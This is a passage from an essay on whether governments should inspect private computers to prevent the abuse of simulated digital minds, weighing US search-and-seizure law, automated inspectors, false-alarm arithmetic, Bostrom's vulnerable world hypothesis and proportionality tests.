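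Critics thought the exception could spread. Justice Brennan, dissenting from the U.S. Supreme Court ruling, warned that if New York's rules made junkyards closely regulated, few businesses would fall outside that category. In 1992, New York's highest court rejected the exception under the state's own constitution. According to Stanford Law School's commentary on a later case, *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), readers may find part of the rationale "tautological", because it treats heavy regulation as a reason why a business has little privacy left to protect. On that reasoning, a government that wanted to inspect hosting companies could begin by regulating them heavily.

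The later case, *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), concerned an ordinance that made hotels record details about their guests, including names, addresses and number plates, keep the records for 90 days and show them to any police officer on demand. An owner who refused risked six months in jail. The U.S. Supreme Court struck down the duty to show the records on demand by five votes to four, because owners had no chance to ask a neutral decision-maker to review the demand before they faced a penalty. Under the ordinance, police could have searched a hotel ten times a day for three months, found nothing, and still arrested the owner for refusing the next search.

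The majority declined to treat hotels as closely regulated. They said the Court had recognised only four such industries (liquor sales, firearms dealing, mining and junkyards) and that hotels, unlike these, are not "intrinsically dangerous". In *An “opportunity for precompliance review” is constitutionally required*, Little says the decision appears to narrow the exception. A company that hosts simulated minds resembles a hotel because it holds other people's private information, but the minds would be much easier to abuse than hotel guests. Lawyers could reasonably argue that such a company is closely regulated or that it isn't.

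The ruling still allows officers to act by surprise. They can get a warrant without telling the owner, or guard the records until a hearing if they reasonably suspect that he will alter them. This matters more with computers than with hotel registers, since an abuser with a few minutes' notice could delete everything.

None of these decisions lets officials inspect an ordinary home without a warrant, consent or an emergency. The junkyard exception rests partly on the weaker privacy of business premises and on the owner's choice to enter a regulated trade. A legislature might try to extend it by requiring a licence for any home computer able to run a mind, but if ordinary computers became powerful enough, nearly every household would need a licence. The exception would then cover most homes, far more than the Court has approved.

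### An inspector that forgets

Bostrom and Shulman would go further than current American law. They propose that society should be able to govern what happens on any hardware that can house digital minds, "including by monitoring privately owned computers". To protect privacy, they suggest the inspector could itself be a digital mind. It would have full access to the computer, report whether any crime was taking place, and then forget everything else it saw. Its source code could be public so that all parties could check how it worked. But they think it is too early to call for government regulation.

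If this worked, the authorities would learn only whether a crime was taking place. American courts have already considered a crude version of such a search. Reason magazine describes the case of a driver named Caballes, in which the Supreme Court held that a police dog's sniff during a lawful traffic stop did not violate his privacy. A sniff reveals only the presence of contraband, and the Court said nobody has a reasonable expectation of privacy in contraband. The magazine adds that new technology may also be able to detect illegal computer files.

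However, the dog smelled only the drugs, whereas the inspector would read everything on the computer to report one fact about it. Bostrom and Shulman themselves suggest that an AI might violate someone's privacy merely by thinking, for instance by inferring their inner thoughts from their public behaviour. If so, an inspector that read a man's diary and then forgot it would still have intruded on him, though much less than one that remembered it.

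Full access creates security problems too. The inspector would need the keys to any encrypted data, and a criminal who stole its access could copy the mind files on every computer it visited. The inspector also shouldn't run on the computer it is examining, because the operator controls that computer and could interfere with the inspection or, since the inspector is a digital mind, mistreat it.

Even if the code were published, people would have to know that the published program was the one doing the inspecting, and that nobody had hidden anything in it, before they could trust it. Bostrom and Shulman discuss this problem for "treaty bots", AI systems that would enforce agreements between parties who distrust each other. The parties could build the system together, but this fails if one of them can't detect what the other has hidden. Or the less expert party could design it and the more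 expert party examine it, if the less expert party can build something good enough. For home inspections, a civil liberties group might design the inspector and the government might check it.

The inspector's report also has to be trustworthy. A court could not convict someone on a machine's report of a crime if the evidence behind it had been erased. If the inspector found abuse, it would have to preserve the evidence or freeze the computer until a judge authorised a second inspection. If it found nothing, it would have to erase everything it had recorded, and somebody would need to verify that it had. As with scanning for images, people would also have to trust whoever decided what it looked for.

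Cryptography might let an operator disclose even less. With a zero-knowledge proof, an operator can prove that a computation followed certain rules without showing anyone the data. Some processors can produce a signed report of the software they have loaded, which an inspector can check remotely. Researchers have proposed using such tools to verify agreements about AI development, where companies and governments would want to keep their models secret. An operator could in principle use them to prove that his distress alarm had stayed on all year, without revealing whose mind he was running.

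But such a proof covers only the computation that the operator submits, so it cannot show that he has no second computer. Producing the proof also usually takes far more computing than running the original program, which may make it impractical for something as demanding as simulating a human mind. Bostrom and Shulman add that wider use of cryptography could make some things easier to hide. No proof could show that a mind did not suffer until someone had defined suffering precisely enough for a program to test for it.

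### Recognising suffering in a computation

An emulated human would be the easiest case because the inspector could ask her whether she was in pain. If she couldn't answer, the inspector could compare her simulated brain activity with recordings from people in pain. Developers might calibrate this test with emulated volunteers who agreed to mild pain and described what they felt. Animal emulations couldn't describe what they felt, but researchers could at least compare them with living animals of the same species.

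Minds with a different design would be much harder to judge. Bostrom and Shulman consider an AI system that controls a virtual animal and learns from rewards. If its designers linked damage sensors in the virtual body to negative reward, it would learn to protect an injured limb and seek virtual painkillers. They think existing algorithms could meet most of the behavioural criteria that scientists use to identify pain in animals. An inspector that relied on behaviour might therefore report abuse in a program that felt nothing.

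The inspector could also miss real suffering. Bostrom and Shulman point out that the same algorithm might work in a purely mathematical environment, where it would have no limbs to protect, and they imagine a "spreadsheet agent" that resembles a sentient animal in structure but has no face or body. The zero point between happiness and suffering can also be unclear, so an inspector that detected a change in a mind's welfare might still not know whether the mind was miserable or just less happy than before.

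It would be simpler to inspect the conditions in which a mind runs, much as housing inspectors check whether wiring is safe without predicting which house will burn down. An inspector could check whether the mind had consented, whether its distress alarm was on and whether it could pause itself. These checks would catch many careless and indifferent operators, and they would not require a theory of consciousness. They would work less well on a deliberate abuser, who could have every setting correct on the day of the inspection, or torment a mind in some way that the rules did not cover.

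### What random checks would achieve

Suppose the authority inspects a random 5% of registered computers each year and always detects abuse when it checks an abuser's computer. An abuser then has about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of escaping for ten years and a 40% chance of being caught. With a ten-year sentence, his expected punishment for a decade of abuse is about four years in prison, compared with five weeks if his chance of ever being caught is 1%. If fear of punishment can deter him at all, a programme like this has a fair chance of doing so.

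The 40% chance of catching an abuser over ten years falls quickly if checks can fail. An inspector who arrives at a random moment and can detect only a running mind will catch someone who abuses minds for four hours a day in one check out of six, which lowers the ten-year chance to about 8%. Logs and saved mind files would raise it again if the abuser kept them. Checking more computers would also help, but checking 20% a year would mean inspecting the average owner every five years.

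### False alarms

As with scanning for child abuse images, most alarms could be false even if the test were very accurate. Suppose inspectors examine 1,000,000 operators, of whom 1,000 are abusers, with a test that flags 99% of abusers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else. It would flag 990 abusers and 9,990 other operators.

| | Abusers | Innocent operators |
|---|---|---|
| Total | 1,000 | 999,000 |
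| Flagged | 990 | 9,990 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 989,010 |

Only about 9% of those flagged are abusers, so if the police raided everyone on the list, they would break into the homes of about ten innocent people for each abuser.

A second test would help a lot if its mistakes were independent of the first test's. Applied to everyone the first test flagged, it would leave about 980 abusers and 100 innocent people still flagged. But both tests could easily make the same mistake. A contented digital actor playing a dying man might set off both tests, and so might an emulated athlete who had chosen to feel the pain of a marathon.

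A positive result is more reliable when the people tested are already under suspicion, because more of them are likely to be abusers. If the police search 1,000 people after tip-offs and 200 of them are abusers, the same test flags 198 abusers and only eight innocent people. Continuous monitoring produces more false alarms because it keeps testing the same innocent people. If it tested each computer once a day, with an independent 1% chance of a false alarm each time, 97% of innocent operators would trigger at least one alarm within a year. Its error rate would have to be thousands of times lower for it to be usable.

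The 99% figure is also invented, because researchers have no verified cases of suffering in minds unlike ours for measuring a test's accuracy.

### Who gets caught first

Inspectors can examine only the computers they know about and read only the data they can unlock. A careless operator registers his computer and hides nothing, but a deliberate abuser who has already removed the safeguards from his software may well leave his computer unregistered or encrypt its data. Inspection could therefore have the same weakness as defaults and catch mostly people who weren't trying to avoid it.

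Suppose a check catches nine in ten careless operators but only one in ten deliberate abusers. If the authority checks 5% of computers a year, it will find about 37% of the careless operators over ten years and about 5% of the deliberate abusers. The programme could report thousands of rescued minds while hardly affecting the people it was set up to catch. Rescuing those minds would still be worthwhile, but an automatic pause might have protected many of them without anyone entering a home.

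The authority could punish people for failing to register a computer or refusing to unlock it. Like a ban on possessing mind files, this would help only once the police had found the computer. It would also risk punishing some innocent people, such as those who had forgotten a password or were determined to protect confidential files.

The junkyard case shows that someone who breaks the rules can still be on the inspectors' list. Burger had no licence, but the police apparently chose junkyards from a list that detectives had compiled, and an open lot full of cars is hard to hide. A data centre is also hard to hide, because it needs a building, a great deal of electricity and people to run it. A computer in a spare room is easier to hide because it doesn't need its own building, much electricity or staff.

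Supporters of inspection can reply that it doesn't have to find every abuser to be useful, because having to hide makes abuse harder. An abuser who must keep his computer secret can't safely use a commercial host, have the computer repaired or expand it much. Some people with a mild wish to abuse a mind would decide it wasn't worth the trouble, just as some would if they had to remove a default first. The most committed would continue, but on a smaller scale.

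Limiting scale could prevent most of the harm even if inspectors never caught anyone. In the earlier example, 990 abusers each caused 10 units of harm and another ten each caused 100,000, for a total of 1,009,900. Suppose inspection of large facilities forces those ten to use hidden computers, on which each can cause only 100 units. The total falls to 10,900, a drop of about 99%, though the number of abusers has not changed. Inspectors would need to visit only the large facilities, not private homes.

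The drop would be much smaller if most of the harm came from the 990, or if the ten could spread the minds they run over many small computers. It would also shrink as computing became cheaper, since a hidden computer could then run many more minds.

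## Does the residue alone justify inspection?

However well defaults, norms and the law worked, a few people would probably still torment simulated minds in private. It is tempting to conclude that society should therefore inspect private computers, but the conclusion needs five premises:

1. Some deliberate abusers will remain.
2. The harm they do is grave.
3. Milder measures cannot stop it.
4. Inspection would stop much of it.
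5. The gain from inspection outweighs the cost.

### What the existence of a residue proves

Some abusers will almost certainly remain, as some offenders do with every crime. People still commit burglary and murder in countries that punish both, and hardly anyone thinks this alone is a reason to search every house. If it were, the police could search everyone for evidence of any crime that some people get away with.

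We can know that some abusers remain without knowing how much harm they do. Ten people who each torment an emulated fly for an evening would do far less harm than ten who each fill a data centre with suffering emulated humans. If programs turned out to be unable to suffer, some people might still try to torture them, but there would be no victims.

The residue is the abuse that milder measures leave behind, so its size depends on how hard a country has tried those measures. If clinics can leak brain scans without being held liable, and no undercover officer has ever joined an abusers' group, the authorities could probably still prevent a good deal of abuse without inspecting anyone.

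Some milder measures would protect the mind itself, wherever it runs. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests minimum standards for the kinds of digital mind that society allows to exist. Sentient minds might have to be able to express their interests freely and accurately, refuse tasks for good reasons, and say that they want to leave their circumstances. In the 2011 forum discussion about the torture of copied minds, one participant suggested making an uploaded mind physically impossible to copy. The participant also suggested giving the mind so much control over its own experience that a hostile operator could do nothing worse than delete it, but admitted that abusers might get vulnerable minds elsewhere or generate them from recipes, so these measures would reduce the abuse without ending it.

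Inspection also might not stop much of the remaining abuse, since abusers can hide from inspectors too. The more determined these abusers are, the less plausible it is that either milder measures or inspection can stop them.

Whether inspection would do more good than harm depends on all of this, and on how it would affect everyone else. The residue establishes only that some abusers will remain, so anyone who wants inspection has to argue for the other four premises separately.

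### When one person could destroy a city

The best-known argument for watching everybody because of a dangerous few is about weapons. Bostrom (2019), in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial), and others shades of grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons were a grey ball rather than a black one because building one takes several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have made one from glass, metal and a battery.

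Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that continued technological progress will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world changes in certain ways. He counts as devastation anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global GDP that lasts over a decade. At present, states can't reliably stop individuals from breaking the law, nobody can reliably make states cooperate, and people have very diverse motives. Bostrom doesn't claim the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false.

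If bombs were this easy to make, the danger would come from the apocalyptic residual, the people willing to destroy civilisation at great cost to themselves. Their motives might be ideological hatred, revenge, extortion, delusion or curiosity. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million is in this group. In a world of eight billion, that would be more than 8,000 people, each able to destroy a city. Deterrence would be inadequate "even if every perpetrator were certain to get caught", because these people would go ahead anyway.

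Bostrom estimates that persuading half of the apocalyptic residual to change their minds might reduce this kind of risk by only 5% or 10%, because we don't know how many attackers it would take to devastate civilisation. The number could be one, ten, a hundred or a thousand, and he treats each tenfold step as about equally likely. Halving the group prevents disaster only if the number needed lies between the group's old size and its new one. A factor of two covers about 0.3 of a tenfold step, so halving the group removes about 10% of the risk if the uncertainty spans three steps, and about 5% if it spans six.

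Bostrom therefore considers stopping attackers before they act. In his "High-tech Panopticon", everyone wears a tag with cameras and microphones, software watches for suspicious activity, and officers review what it flags. He calculates that this would cost less than 1% of world GDP if the price fell to about $140 per person per year. He predicts that after the loss of a few great cities, the public would probably support locking up a hundred innocent people for every real plotter.

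Not every danger in the paper requires such measures. Bostrom also imagines a climate so sensitive that ordinary emissions would devastate civilisation. The harm would come from a great many people each adding a little. Dangerous levels take time to build up, governments can hold polluters to account afterwards, and it is tolerable if a few escape. More surveillance would be unnecessary unless the harmful behaviour was very hard to observe.

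### Which danger simulated cruelty resembles

Like Bostrom's bombers, people who abuse simulated minds would be few and have unusual motives, and the threat of punishment would not stop them all. But the harm they do would add up, as it does with emissions. If every abuser does the same amount of harm, halving their number halves the harm, whereas halving the number of potential bombers might reduce the risk by only a tenth. Imperfect measures are therefore much more useful against cruelty than against the easy bomb, and they could do a great deal of good without stopping every abuser.

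The comparison with emissions makes the remaining abuse seem less serious than it is, for two reasons. Abuse inside a private computer is very hard to observe, which is the condition under which Bostrom thinks more surveillance might be needed. Every abuser who escapes also has a victim, whereas a polluter who escapes adds too little to hurt anyone in particular. It would be callous to call that tolerable, but undetected murderers have victims too, and countries try to catch murderers without watching everyone all the time.

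Simulated cruelty would be more like the easy bomb if one operator could do as much harm as destroying a city. Someone with enough hardware to torment a million human minds might be able to. The man in the spare room, with his single computer, could not unless home hardware became vastly more powerful. So Bostrom's argument, applied to simulated minds, supports watching very large computers much more than it supports watching all computers.

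Bostrom's argument about timing also applies poorly to simulated minds. He thinks a surveillance system may have to be ready before anyone needs it, because a blogger could publish a recipe for mass destruction with only hours or days of warning. Governments would probably have longer to prepare for simulated human minds. Researchers would presumably emulate smaller brains first, and even after the first human emulation, years could pass before ordinary people could afford to run one.

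Bostrom calls his argument a pro tanto reason for stronger surveillance, meaning a reason that other considerations may outweigh. He says little about those considerations because he thinks people already know them well, but he mentions that surveillance could help despots survive rebellions and make people afraid to say anything provocative.

The economist Robin Hanson thinks it is a mistake to look for new benefits of stronger government without also looking for new dangers. In his reply, *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, he worries that "bad cases make bad law", because it is very hard to weigh unlikely disasters that call for more government against unlikely disasters that call for less. He also doubts that technology is making individuals more destructive, and says he has yet to see a data series showing this. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone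 could kill no more people than someone could 2,000 years ago.

The trend might be different with simulated minds, because cheaper computing would let each abuser run more of them. But Hanson's worry about extreme cases applies here too. A legislature that heard about a sadist with a billion victims could easily pass a law that mainly let officials read everyone's private files.

Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, takes Bostrom's hypothesis more seriously than Hanson does, but thinks the history of the Stasi and the KGB should make us extremely hesitant to accept ubiquitous surveillance. He asks whether someone could design "provably beneficial surveillance", which would detect catastrophic threats while very strongly guaranteeing people's liberties. He is encouraged that Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi knew about most citizens, yet seems to do people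 relatively little harm, though he acknowledges that Apple does not have power of life and death over him. An inspectorate backed by police would have more power than Apple, so Apple's restraint is weak evidence about how inspectors would behave.

### Why nobody searches every home

One participant in the 2011 forum discussion proposed an association against torture. Anyone willing to follow its rules could join. Members would deal only with each other and submit to random surprise inspections of their computers. The association would expel anyone who mistreated an emulated mind, and it would use violence to keep everyone else from having emulation technology.

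Another participant replied by rewriting the rules for an association against abuse. Members would submit to surprise home inspections to check whether they were mistreating their children, spouses, elderly relatives or pets. The association would use violence to stop non-members from living with another person or keeping a pet. The participant did not expect this to happen soon. Somebody asked whether we don't already have this, since governments punish abuse and nobody can easily opt out. The participant answered that the police need a good reason to enter a home, which is very different from everyone knowing that an inspector might arrive at any moment.

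The parody's argument is that if hidden cruelty by a few people justified inspecting every computer, then hidden cruelty to children and animals would justify inspecting every home. Most people don't think it does, even though we know that these victims exist and can suffer, which we don't know about simulated minds.

A supporter of inspection could accept the comparison and say that we should search homes too. This would be consistent, but it makes the proposal much harder to accept. A more promising argument is that computers could hold far more victims than homes and hide them better. A house contains at most a few children and pets, while a powerful computer might contain thousands of minds. Most children eventually meet a teacher, a doctor or a neighbour who may notice that something is wrong, while a simulated mind might never meet anyone except its abuser.

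Scale is a good reason to treat a data centre differently from a house, but not to treat every computer differently. A man who can run only one mind at a time has no more victims at any moment than a violent parent. If he could run thousands at home, the comparison would no longer be fair, and the argument from consistency would be much weaker.

Invisibility is partly a matter of degree. A baby may see nobody outside the family for weeks, and police discovered the abuse of the Welsh marmoset only because they had seized its owner's phone for another reason. Few people would therefore want officials to inspect every home with a baby or a marmoset. Invisibility strengthens the case for doing something, but it also makes abuse harder for inspectors to find, so it doesn't show that inspection would work.

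Doing nothing would also be inconsistent. If an emulated child can suffer as much as any other child, she deserves comparable protection, such as specialist officers, a place for witnesses to report suspicions, and a law that lets the police enter when they have good evidence. Anyone who supports these protections for other children but would leave simulated minds to the conscience of the computer's owner needs to explain the difference.

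### Testing three kinds of search for proportionality

Courts in many countries use a proportionality test to decide whether the state may limit a right. They ask whether the measure helps achieve a legitimate aim (suitability), whether a less intrusive measure would achieve it equally well (necessity), and whether the benefit is worth the intrusion (balance).

American courts sometimes ask similar questions. *Why Is It Wrong To Punish Thought?* (Mendlow, 2018) discusses a Supreme Court ruling on when the government may forcibly medicate a mentally ill defendant to make him fit for trial. Among other conditions, the treatment must be medically appropriate and necessary even after the court has considered less intrusive alternatives, so showing that the drugs work is not enough.

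Universal inspection would probably pass the test of suitability, which is not demanding. Inspectors would find some suffering minds, even if most of them belonged to careless operators. Inspection would do worse on the test of necessity while a country still had milder measures to try. Those measures might never reach the man in the spare room, as a supporter could point out, but a scanner on his disconnected computer would not expose him either. To find him, the authorities would have to send someone to every house.

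The balance depends on how much each abuser does. Suppose ten million computers can run a mind, and 1,000 of the owners are deliberate abusers. If inspectors check a random 5% each year, they will visit 500,000 owners, including about 50 abusers. If abusers hide so well that a check exposes only one in ten, the inspectors will catch five, or one for every 100,000 visits. If he torments one mind for four hours a night, catching him prevents 1,460 hours of suffering a year. If he torments 10,000 minds, it prevents 14.6 million hours. Somebody could reasonably think that 100,000 visits were too many in the first case and well worth it in the second, although the number of abusers is the same. (Fear of inspection might also deter other abusers, which would improve the balance in both cases.)

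Monitors built into chips would make the visits unnecessary but create a security risk. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) discusses chips that examine their own computations for malicious uses of AI. It argues that these would be at least a government-mandated security vulnerability, and at worst a backdoor for watching all AI computing on those chips. A thief might use the same vulnerability to steal the minds the monitors were meant to protect.

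Checks on large hardware alone would do better on all three questions. They suit the aim because large facilities are hard to hide and their owners could do the most harm. The balance is also better because most owners are companies, so inspectors would not have to enter homes. They would still need to protect customers' data and the privacy of any minds living in the facilities. The checks are less clearly necessary, since staff might report abuse in a data centre without them. But staff whose wages depend on the owner may keep quiet, and it seems reasonable not to rely on them when thousands of minds could be at risk.

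The difficult part would be deciding what counts as large. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) discusses a similar problem in enforcing a halt to dangerous AI development. It suggests using total computing speed or power use to choose which computer clusters to monitor, ideally with methods that preserve privacy. It leaves open how to stop people from using gaming processors and other consumer hardware instead.

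Inspecting every computer above a fixed speed could slowly turn into universal inspection. Suppose a country inspects only computers powerful enough to run 1,000 human minds. If costs fell as fast as in the earlier example, home computers could reach that threshold about twenty years after they could first run a single mind. The law would then cover homes, which it was never meant to do. The legislature could prevent this by raising the threshold, but people could then torment more minds at home without inspection. It would have to decide again whether keeping inspectors out of homes mattered more than preventing that abuse, and the original decision to inspect data centres would not settle the question.

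Suspicion-based searches, supported by informants and undercover officers, pass the test most easily. They have exposed people who torture animals, so they would probably expose people who shared or sold the torture of simulated minds. Few effective measures would intrude on fewer innocent people, although some would still be affected, as when activists linked an innocent man in Tokyo to a cat-torture account. But these searches would miss most abusers who act alone and tell nobody. If those abusers caused most of the harm, that would be a much better argument for wider inspection than the mere fact that they exist.

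### Whether a private computation is like a thought

Some people might object that what happens inside a person's computer is no more the state's business than what happens inside his head. Legal scholars usually say that the state should not punish thoughts because thoughts are harmless, innocent or impossible to prove. Mendlow rejects these reasons. A firm intention to kill someone, for example, can be as dangerous as reckless driving, which the state punishes.

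Mendlow bases the ban on two other principles. One is a right of mental integrity, which protects people from direct and forcible manipulation of their minds. The other, which he calls the Enforceability Constraint, is that the state may punish something only if it may in principle use force to stop it. It would be wrong for the state to stop a thought by forcing a mind-altering drug on the thinker merely because the thought was wicked, so it is also wrong to punish him for having it.

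This argument doesn't protect someone who torments a simulated mind, because the police can stop the program without altering anything in his head, and the mind in the computer belongs to somebody else. Mendlow also describes how the Supreme Court distinguished pornography made with real children, which the government may ban because of the harm to them, from images that only appear to show children. The government argued that such images would encourage paedophiles, but the Court held that this was not a sufficient reason to ban them. By the same reasoning, a government could ban the torture of simulated minds but might not be able to ban a convincing imitation that feels nothing.

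However, the power to stop a crime does not permit every method of stopping it. In one of Mendlow's examples, a man makes illegal drugs in a treehouse, and the police can stop him only by cutting down the tree, which would paralyse him. They may not cut it down, even though he has no right to make the drugs. Similarly, the fact that nobody has a right to torture a simulated mind doesn't settle whether the police may search ten million computers to find one.

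Mendlow's right of mental integrity protects people from manipulation but not from observation, so it does not cover searches. He says that the state does not violate it by questioning, following or watching someone who intends to commit a crime. An opponent of inspection would need a separate right to mental privacy. Scientific American's *Do We Have a Right to Mental Privacy and Cognitive Liberty?*, which is about technology that reads the brain, quotes Orwell's line in *1984* that nothing was your own "except the few cubic centimeters inside your skull". Most of us would feel that reading a diary on someone's computer is less intrusive than reading their brain, but more intrusive than checking their wiring.

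An inspector who examines a computer running emulated people is also examining their thoughts. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) imagines an AI called Emma who is like a normal human in essential respects. Her developers constantly monitor her behaviour and thinking during training, usually without her knowledge, because they need to know how she acts when she thinks nobody is watching. The paper argues that this probably wrongs her, as constant digital surveillance would wrong the citizens of a totalitarian state. Her consent would not make the monitoring acceptable if her developers had shaped her mind to give it. A programme that inspects simulated minds to protect them could therefore wrong many who are content.

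An automated inspector may not avoid the problem, even though no person sees anything. The ACLU, an American civil liberties organisation, argues that people dislike being watched because they fear bad consequences from what they say or do, and that computers can bring about such consequences too. This is a good objection to an inspector that reports everything it classifies as objectionable. It is a weaker objection to the inspector that Bostrom and Shulman propose, which would report only crimes and keep no record of anything else. If it worked as promised, innocent people would have little to fear except false alarms. But anyone who doubted the promise would still be careful about what he wrote in his diary.

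### Inspectors who abuse their access

Bostrom's reasoning about large groups also applies to inspectors. If a country employed 10,000 of them, a few would probably be cruel. A sadist would have a particular reason to apply, because the job would give him access to thousands of mind files and teach him how to avoid an inspection. If he copied a single file and gave it away, other abusers could keep copying it indefinitely, so one corrupt inspector might create more victims than his honest colleagues rescued.

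Inspectors could also help torturers without intending to. Privacy International's *…it can protect us from torture* describes how the British intelligence service MI6 shared intelligence with the CIA and Libya's security agency. This led to the abduction in Thailand in 2004 of Abdel Hakim Belhaj, an opponent of Muammar Gaddafi's regime in Libya, and his wife, Fatima Boudchar, who was four and a half months pregnant. Belhaj's captors imprisoned him for six years, tortured him and sentenced him to death. The British prime minister, Theresa May, apologised in 2018 for Britain's role.

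This is one case, and it involved intelligence about people rather than inspections of computers. But it shows that information collected by a democratic state can end up helping a regime that tortures people. A list of every computer that holds an emulated person would be valuable to such a regime, particularly if some of those people were copies of its opponents.

Good design could reduce these dangers. Bostrom suggests "structured transparency", in which a surveillance system works only if several independent parties give permission, and each official sees only what he needs. Nielsen points out that most existing surveillance systems have little outside oversight. He finds this encouraging because it leaves obvious room for improvement. An automated inspector that deleted what it saw would give a sadistic official fewer chances to take anything.

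These safeguards work best against individual officials who break the rules, but a government can change the rules. Bostrom quotes a warning from the writer Julian Sanchez about cameras that the state installs in every home but switches on only with a warrant. Officials might respect the law for many years, but the cameras would still be there if worse people came to power. Bostrom accepts that building such a system is risky even if nobody intends to misuse it, but he thinks the risk might be worth taking to prevent the devastation of civilisation. The risk is much harder to justify for a much smaller threat, especially since a tyrant with access to every computer could torment far more minds than private abusers.

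If inspectors checked only large hardware, a future tyrant would inherit access to data centres but not to every home. He would still have access to most simulated minds if most of them lived in data centres.

### A risk the victims never accepted

When a society decides not to search every home, its adults accept a slightly higher risk of undiscovered crime in exchange for their own privacy. A simulated mind in a locked room also bears this risk, but its abuser gets the privacy. It seems unfair for operators to decide that their privacy is worth a risk that falls almost entirely on somebody else.

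Babies and animals are in much the same position, since they never agreed to the privacy of the home and gain little from it when their carers are cruel. Either privacy may sometimes prevail even when the victims did not consent, or we protect babies and animals too little. The lack of consent is a reason to count the victims' interests fully, but it doesn't mean that these interests always outweigh everyone else's.

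Many simulated minds might also want privacy. One way to take all of them into account is to ask what a mind would choose if it did not know who its operator would be. Suppose again that there are ten million operators, including 1,000 abusers, and that each runs one mind. The mind then has a 1 in 10,000 chance of belonging to an abuser. It might accept that chance to avoid a lifetime of inspections, as many people accept small risks for freedom, though even this chance could be too high if the torture were terrible enough.

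If each abuser runs 10,000 minds and everyone else still runs one, abusers run about half of all minds. At those odds, almost any mind would give up its privacy for a good chance of rescue. But if inspectors could find only the computers of people with nothing to hide, minds would lose their privacy without gaining any chance of rescue.
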